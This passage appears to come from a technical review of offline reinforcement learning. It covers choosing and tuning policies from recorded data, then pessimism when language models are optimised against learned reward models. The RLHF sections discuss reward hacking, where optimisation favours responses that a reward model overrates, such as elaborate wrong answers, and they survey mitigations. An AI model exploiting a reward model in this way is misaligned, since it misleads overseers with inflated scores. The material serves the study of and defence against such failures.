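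Ryu and colleagues tested PUB on decision problems made from three classification datasets, choosing among 48 policies from six learning methods with eight settings each. Over 50 runs, PUB's choices had the highest average improvement in five of nine combinations of dataset and sample size, and the paper reports no significant difference from the best method in the other four. The chosen policies improved on an unregularised one by 36 to 45 percent with 1 percent of the data, and by 1 to 16 percent with all of it. The empirical Bernstein bound did almost as well as PUB.

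These results concern single decisions. Applying PUB to whole trajectories would require multiplying the ratios for every step, so V could grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### When selection is as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is no easier than estimating every policy's return, even though choosing depends only on how the policies rank. They prove this by converting any selection method into a method for estimating returns.

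Suppose we want to know a policy's return, which lies between 0 and 100. We add a first step to the task, where the options are to stop and receive a known reward of 50 or to continue with the policy. A reliable selection method will continue if the policy is worth clearly more than 50 and stop if it is worth clearly less. We then change the known reward to 75 if it continued, or 25 if it stopped, and run the selection again. After about seven selections, we know the return to within 1. So if a method could select policies reliably from only a few records, we could evaluate a policy with only a few more.

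Evaluating policies from recorded data is extremely hard without further assumptions, so selecting among them is too. With A actions and H steps, a method that reliably selects a policy within ε of the best candidate needs on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² recorded episodes in the worst case, regardless of which policy collected them. With two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

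Some problems can be much easier. If all the candidate policies are equally good, any choice is right, even if their shared return is hard to estimate. Fitted Q evaluation also needs far fewer records when the data cover every candidate and the regression model can represent the necessary value functions.

Good data coverage does not guarantee that a policy can be evaluated from few samples. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs evaluation problems where the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 and the learner knows that one of two value functions is correct. The number of samples needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. Ignoring constants, a task with 10^18 states, a small number for an image-based task, would need at least a million samples.

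### Choosing among estimators

If fitted Q evaluation produces different value functions with different settings, the hospital has to choose among them. It can check how closely each one satisfies the Bellman equation on held-back records, but averaging the squared errors can reject the correct function. The error for a single record is the value of the recorded state and action minus the sum of the recorded reward and the discounted value of the next state.

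Suppose a task starts in state A, which gives no reward and leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The good state then gives a reward of 10 and the bad one gives 0, and the task ends. Without discounting, the true values of the three states are 5, 10 and 0. A rival function values them at 5, 7.5 and 2.5. With unlimited data, the average scores per episode are as follows, and the lowest score wins:

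| Score | True values | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Squared one-step error | 25 | 12.5 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 0 | 12.5 |
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 0 | 4.7 |

The squared error penalises the true function because the next state is worth either 10 or 0, never the average of 5. LSTD-Tournament, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, avoids this by averaging the errors before removing their signs. It multiplies each one-step error by the value that one of the candidates gives to the state and action where the error occurred, averages the products, and takes the absolute value. A candidate's score is its largest result across all the candidates used as multipliers. The true function's errors average zero in every state, so its score is zero apart from sampling error.

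Testing such selectors requires candidates of known quality. Earlier tests often trained the candidates with fitted Q evaluation, which can be unstable. Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead changed the gravity or noise in the Hopper simulator to make 15 variants of each kind. One variant served as the real environment and supplied 3,200 recorded transitions. Every test policy had a value function in each variant, and the selectors had to choose among these functions. The selectors needed each function's value at only 6,400 points, so the researchers could calculate the values by averaging 128 simulated runs instead of training a network.

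LSTD-Tournament was the most dependable selector. Some others did better in particular environments but failed badly elsewhere. Selectors that compared predicted next states did poorly when noise was high, and methods with access to the full simulators generally did no better than LSTD-Tournament. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed by a moderate amount, because nearly identical candidates produce similar results and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

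*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) introduces pairwise Bellman validation, which multiplies a candidate's one-step errors by its difference from another candidate. The ideal multiplier would be the candidate's own error, and its difference from a nearly correct candidate approximates that error. Comparing a good candidate with a bad one could make the good one's error score too high, so the method subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference.

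The table shows the average error in predicted return. Hopper errors are in units of return. DeepOPE covers four simulated robots, and its errors are fractions of the range between the best and worst test policies.

| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.59 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.73 |

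An average error of 60 percent of the whole range is too large for a hospital to rely on the predicted return, though the ranking of policies could still be right if the errors were similar for all of them. The selected policy also cannot be better than the best candidate.

The theory behind van der Laan and colleagues' method bounds the chosen function's error in terms of the best candidate's error. The bound requires differences between candidates to show up in one-step errors under the recorded data, and it is looser when they show up only weakly. Even when the data come from the policy being evaluated, the bound can include 200 times the best candidate's average one-step error at γ = 0.99. A weighted version removes the requirement on candidate differences but needs an estimate of how often the policy visits each state. Neither version gives a margin to subtract when comparing policies,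 because the user does not know the best candidate's error.

### Tuning with a posterior over environments

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of learned models for training, evaluation and tuning. Its algorithm, SOReL, trains an ensemble with randomised priors to approximate a posterior over environments. As in Ghosh and colleagues' approach, the policy learns to adapt as it gets more evidence about which environment it is in. SOReL then runs the policy in environments drawn from the posterior. The median return estimates real performance, and the spread of returns indicates how reliable that estimate is.

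The method first chooses the environment model's settings using the posterior information loss, the expected divergence between the posterior's predictions and the true dynamics. This loss bounds the policy's regret, and the paper estimates it from recorded data. Once the model is good enough by this measure, the method uses the median predicted return to choose the settings of the algorithm that trains the policy.

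On simulated robots, SOReL's return estimates had less than a quarter of the average error of fitted Q evaluation, even though fitted Q evaluation's settings had been tuned with trials. A companion method, TOReL, uses the same signals to tune other algorithms, including implicit Q-learning and ReBRAC. TOReL did as well as or better than selection by off-policy evaluation, and was competitive with a method that uses real trials for tuning.

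The median is a less cautious criterion than a lower confidence bound. If two settings have the same median, SOReL's value criterion scores them equally even if one has a much wider spread, so the user has to consider the spread separately. The loss can also be estimated only where there are records, so a low loss is weaker evidence about a policy that reaches situations the records don't cover. Fellows and colleagues prove that regret falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records, but the proof requires regularity conditions on the model.

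### Choosing a bus policy by its own value estimate

*From Observation to Intervention*, by Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), deals with the selection problem in an applied setting. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch up, because a late bus meets more passengers and falls further behind. Holding a bus briefly at a stop can restore the spacing. The researchers had location records from Chengdu, China, but the operator had not held any buses. So the researchers treated unusually long travel times between stops as deliberate holds and trained a policy on the result.

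The method's settings are chosen using the values that its value network predicts during offline training. This needs no simulator, but the published training procedure doesn't subtract any uncertainty from these values. A setting that makes the network overestimate more can therefore look better, just as the lucky actions did in the thousand-action example. If the candidates included different pessimism coefficients, this criterion would tend to favour the least pessimistic one.

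The policy still performed about as well as a carefully tuned online learner in a simulator of the route, after training on less than half a month of records. Random delays in those records looked like a wide range of holds, so overestimation may have been mild. If so, the criterion would be workable here, but that would not make it safe for datasets with large gaps. The simulator also cannot fully test whether recorded delays can stand in for deliberate holds, because heavy traffic that delays one bus may also delay the next, while a deliberate hold would not. A lower bound on each candidate's return, computed from separate records, would guard against sampling error but not against this difference.

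### Using a few trials

Trials measure a policy directly, so they do not depend on how well the records cover it. If two policies' average returns differ by 10 and each policy's returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20, then 22 runs of each are enough to identify the better one about 95 percent of the time. Trying every coefficient would still take many runs, so the offline stage has to narrow them to a short list.

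HiP3, the algorithm in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, produces a pool of policies at several levels of pessimism because the best level can depend on where the policy will act. In one test, the most pessimistic policy adapted best to the original task, while the most optimistic one adapted best after the researchers changed the task's dynamics and rewards.

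Training with several fixed coefficients could miss useful compromises. Suppose three policies have scores for predicted return and certainty of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). No weighted average of the two scores ranks the middle policy first, because its average is always 4 and one of the others always averages at least 5. HiP3 instead trains policies toward particular ratios of the two scores and drops any policy that scores lower than another on both. On four datasets, this gave a final score of 82.1, compared with 62.6 for a pool trained with five fixed weightings.

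Before fine-tuning, HiP3 runs the policies in the new task and keeps the best few. At each later step, it chooses one based on the current state and updates it with the result. After 100,000 steps on changed versions of 12 robot tasks, HiP3 averaged 77.3, while MBPO trained from scratch averaged 59.4. Ranking the initial pool by fitted Q evaluation instead of trial runs lowered the score on the four datasets only from 82.1 to 78.4. But the later fine-tuning could have corrected a poor initial ranking, so this does not show that fitted Q evaluation would choose well for a hospital that allows no trials.

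When trials are scarce, using more of them to test policies leaves fewer for improvement. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) illustrates this with two candidates and three rounds of fine-tuning, after which the user keeps the best version found. Each round with the first candidate gives a policy worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Each round with the second gives a policy worth 3 with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The best plan starts with the first candidate if p is 0.6 but with the second if p is 0.9, because the user can then almost certainly get a policy worth 1 from the first candidate in the remaining rounds.

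Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm fits a short trend line to each candidate's recent returns and fine-tunes the one with the highest upper confidence bound on its future performance. In simulated tasks, it did better than committing to one policy or dividing the budget equally. This optimistic rule suits settings where results can correct a mistaken estimate. They also found that fine-tuning sometimes made policies worse, so the trials themselves can be harmful. A hospital could first use offline lower bounds to exclude candidates that might do serious harm, then use an optimistic rule to divide its trials among the rest.

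## Does pessimism help when language models are optimised against a learned reward?

Developers who train language models on human feedback face the same problem. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, to these comparisons. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer response y to response y′ with probability

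1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

where r is the score. A response that scores 1 higher should win about 73 percent of the time. The comparisons are a fixed dataset, so a search for high scores tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

When a language model is optimised against a learned reward, the prompt is the state, the response is the action and the language model is the policy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the transitions are known, since adding a given word to a text always gives the same longer text. Only the reward is uncertain, which makes the problem more like the thousand-action example than the hospital one. The base model, meaning the language model before optimisation, corresponds to the behaviour policy, because reward models tend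 to be most accurate on its typical responses.

### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model leaves the language model unchanged. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the base model answers a maths question as follows:

| Response | Share of responses | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
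| Wrong | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but elaborate | 1% | 2 | 0 |

Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no elaborate wrong one. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

| N | Average score | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 30% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 88% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.004% |

The score keeps rising, but quality peaks at N = 10. After that, extra samples mostly increase the chance of finding an elaborate wrong answer.

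Real reward models show the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applied best-of-N to a small Llama model. On the primary-school maths problems in GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. On the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the scores over the base model's responses. For a comparison policy π*, they measure coverage by a concentrability coefficient that averages the ratio instead of taking its largest value:

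C = the average of π*(y) / π_ref(y) over responses y from π*

where π_ref is the base model. In the example, ε² is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. A policy that gives only the base model's correct answers has C = 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

Their bound on the quality lost by best-of-N has one term proportional to C/N and another proportional to ε√N. As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Even with the best N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas no algorithm can guarantee a loss of lower order than ε·√C. If ε is 0.001 and we ignore the other factors, these are 0.01 and 0.001.

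### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that reaches the better rate. It aims for the policy π that maximises

E_π[ r̂(y) ] − β · ½ · E_ref[ (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² ]

where r̂ is the learned score and E_ref is the average over the base model's responses. The second average is the χ²-divergence, a measure of how far π departs from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each response's probability under the base model by a weight:

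w(y) = max( (r̂(y) − λ) / β, 0 )

The constant λ makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm approximates this policy by rejection sampling:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average weight of these responses is 1.
3. Go through N responses, accepting each with probability w(y)/M, where M is the weight of a response with the highest possible score.
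4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one more draw from the base model.

In the maths example with β = 0.32, λ is 0. A correct answer has a weight of about 3.1, and an elaborate wrong answer has a weight of 6.25, which equals M. The algorithm therefore accepts every elaborate wrong answer, half of the correct answers and no ordinary wrong ones, and it needs about six draws on average. Its answer is correct with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.01), or 94 percent. Raising N to 1,000 barely changes this probability, whereas best-of-N would almost always be wrong with that many samples.

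The result depends on β:

| β | Correct | Wrong but elaborate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 47% |

Developers who fine-tune a language model against a reward model usually penalise a different measure of departure, the KL divergence. The weights then grow exponentially with the score, which favours the elaborate answers more strongly. In this example, the model answers correctly at most 64 percent of the time, whatever the KL coefficient.

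Huang and colleagues prove that the loss of their algorithm is at most a constant times

ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β

once N exceeds roughly the highest possible score divided by β. N doesn't appear in the bound, so more samples can't weaken the guarantee. Actual quality can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. Setting β to ε/√C gives the best possible rate, but developers usually know neither ε nor C. They therefore have to tune β, though they no longer have to limit N as well.

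The experiments used three sets of maths and science questions, several small language models and four reward models. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with one response from the base model, Mistral-7B. Both methods could use up to 8,192 responses per question. MATH consists of competition problems. OASST is the smallest reward model and ARMO is the largest.

| Task and reward model | Inference-time pessimism | Best-of-N |
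|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | +4% | −12% |
| GSM8K, ARMO | +53% | +64% |
| MATH, OASST | +10% | −20% |
| MATH, ARMO | +91% | +102% |

Pessimism prevented large losses with the weak reward model but gave up some of the gains with the strong one. On one GSM8K problem, ARMO's highest scores all went to correct answers, so pessimism had no errors to prevent. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each setting but kept N fixed for best-of-N. They report that best-of-N with a well-tuned N did about as well, which their theory predicts for tasks where answers are simply right or wrong. A smaller test on open-ended prompts was too noisy to separate the methods.

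### Limiting departure or measuring uncertainty

Huang and colleagues' χ² penalty depends only on how much more often the new policy gives a response than the base model does, so it is a proximal method in the terms used earlier. They describe the penalty as adapting to uncertainty in the reward model, but the algorithm never estimates how uncertain a particular score is.

The link to uncertainty is a worst-case argument. If the mean squared error is ε², the score of a response with probability p under the base model can be wrong by at most ε/√p. If we treat the elaborate wrong answers as a single response, this limit is 0.2/√0.01 = 2, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates them. The limit shrinks as p grows, much as a count-based margin shrinks with the number of records. But it is the same for any two equally rare responses, even if the reward model scores one of them accurately.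 Buckman and colleagues objected that proximal penalties do not weaken as data accumulate. The recommended β does fall as the reward model improves, but the user has to know that ε has fallen to lower it.

Yu, Wu and Block instead subtract a separate uncertainty estimate from each score. They get the estimate from a version of random network distillation that trains the predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, rather than a random network's output. Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0 percent with the reward model's features and at most 74.9 percent with random features.

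They trained the predictor on GSM8K problems only and then tested it on all three tasks. The table shows accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest uncertainty | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Subtracting uncertainty helped on every task, but ignoring the reward altogether worked better on the two harder ones. A low prediction error may therefore itself indicate quality, for example because familiar responses follow the required answer format. In one case, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the uncertainty penalty moved it to 996th place. The method clearly reduced reward hacking, but these results don't show that its uncertainty estimate matches the size of the reward model's errors.

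### Judging responses by win rate

The case against best-of-N depends on measuring success by average quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead use the win rate, which is the probability that a response beats a fresh response from the base model, with ties counting as half. They argue that this fits how developers train reward models, since people supply comparisons rather than numerical ratings. Block also co-wrote the inference-time pessimism paper.

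They measure the reward model's error, ε_pw, by how often it misranks two responses from the base model. Doubling every score leaves this error unchanged, as it should, because best-of-N would still make the same choices. The squared error would change. Their bound on the win rate lost by best-of-N is proportional to

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw)

where E_M is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the base model's. In the maths example, always answering correctly requires raising the probability of each correct answer by a factor of 3.3. With M = 2, E_M is 1 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.4, and with M above 3.3 it is zero.

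For any algorithm, there are problems on which the loss is at least a constant times the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Huang and colleagues' worst cases involve rare responses with very high true rewards. Missing such a response lowers average quality a lot but barely changes the win rate, so the two results are consistent.

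The appropriate measure depends on the use. Suppose a medical chatbot gives slightly better advice than the base model 95 percent of the time and dangerous advice otherwise. Its win rate is 95 percent, but its average quality could be much worse than the base model's.

Best-of-N still suffers from reward hacking under the win rate if N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the sample. In the maths example, M = 10 gives a correct answer about 90 percent of the time however large N is, because the top tenth contains one elaborate wrong answer for every nine correct ones. The best M gives 97 percent, slightly more than the 94 percent from inference-time pessimism. They also prove that on some problems the χ² method's shortfall is many times larger than this variant's, even with the best β. But M needs tuning too, because M = 100 would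 return only elaborate wrong answers.

### Setting the degree of pessimism for each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the amount of caution to each prompt's score distribution. It calls the distribution heavy-tailed if many responses score close to the maximum, and light-tailed if high scores are rare. Its analysis favours pessimism for heavy tails, where strong optimisation mostly adds distortion, and optimism for light tails, where a cautious rule gives too little weight to the few high-scoring responses.

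The algorithm scales scores to between 0 and 1 and estimates the tail from the K highest, using the Hill estimator:

κ = average of log( (1 − r_K+1) / (1 − r_i) ) over the top K scores r_i

Here r_K+1 is the next score below the top K. The algorithm then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant the user chooses. Values of α near 1 give the exponential weights of the KL penalty, and values near 2 give linear weights like those of inference-time pessimism.

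Suppose K is 2 and κ₀ is 0.1. If the three highest scores are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90, κ is about 1.26 and α is 1.93, so the rule is cautious. If they are 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, κ is about 0.03 and α is 1.23, which is much closer to the optimistic end.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with up to 1,024 responses per prompt on GSM8K, MATH and part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Best-of-N eventually lost accuracy, while inference-time pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than inference-time pessimism and did not later decline as Best-of-N did. They found a similar pattern on open-ended prompts, but they used a second reward model's scores as the true quality, so that result may not reflect human judgement.

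The Hill estimator measures only the tail of the scores, so it can't show whether a rare high score belongs to an outstanding response or to one that the reward model badly overrates. The estimate is also noisy with fewer than about 50 responses.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward-model ensembles estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models, as value ensembles do. Hahami and colleagues summarise two studies from 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues compared the mean score with two pessimistic rules, the minimum score and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and found that both pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for both best-of-N and fine-tuning, but found that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking because their members can share the same errors. They also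 found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

−β · log( average of e^(−r_i/β) over the members' scores r_i )

The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

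The normal approximation can fail badly. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.71. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the approximation gives 0.6 − 3.56 = −2.96, far below any member's score. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance, with a relative error of about √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, or 71 percent with five and 100 percent with three.

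Recent work has focused on reducing the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two designs in which the members share one large network. In the first, the members differ only in their final layer. In the second, each member has its own small set of adjustments to the shared weights. The paper cites a comparison in which the second design was more effective against reward hacking.

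Some methods need no ensemble. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features point in directions that are rare among the responses of the fine-tuned starting model. The penalty has the same form as the linear uncertainty function of Jin and colleagues, but its matrix is computed from the starting model's responses rather than from the human comparisons. It therefore measures how unfamiliar a response is, rather than directly measuring how much evidence supports its score.

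A developer with access to a stronger language model can also use an uncertainty estimate to decide when to consult that model, instead of subtracting the estimate from the score. Hahami and colleagues mention a 2026 method that sends responses with uncertain scores to a stronger model for judgement.

### "Pessimism's Paradox"

Developers may also train a language model in two stages, first on recorded comparisons and then on new responses scored by a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative training in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second.

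They started with Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, and trained three versions of it with direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each version used a different value of β, a coefficient that controls how closely the result stays to the starting model. They then trained each version further on GSM8K problems. The reward was the mean score from three Qwen3-1.7B reward models, each trained on a different resample of general preference data.

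To measure hacking, they divided the reward and the true accuracy each by its starting value, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and added up the positive differences over the run.

| β | Hacking measure | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The measure was almost five times as high for the most conservative version as for the least, but the paper reports only one result for each β, without error bars. Three values have six possible orders, so a steady increase would occur by chance one time in six, which is too often to support the paper's claim of significance at the 5 percent level. The penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the first stage.

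The hacking measure also has problems. For the least conservative version, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because no answer was correct at the start, so the formula divided later accuracy by a tiny constant. The measure ignores negative differences, so the version's low total may come partly from this normalisation.

Sahoo and colleagues' measurements give little support to their suggestion that conservative training makes responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. Entropy, a measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions, and the proof in their appendix implies that it should rise with β, not fall. The average distance from the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163 as β increased, so the more conservative versions produced more familiar responses. Disagreement between the reward models did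 rise, but with only three models its size is very uncertain.

The paper acknowledges that its results come from one model family and three values of β, and that its fitted curve passes through all three points by construction. The recommended upper limit of 1.082 for β comes from this curve, so there is little reason to apply that limit elsewhere. The experiment also tests only one kind of pessimism. Direct preference optimisation limits how far the model moves from the starting model, and the second stage maximised the ensemble's mean score without subtracting the disagreement among its members.
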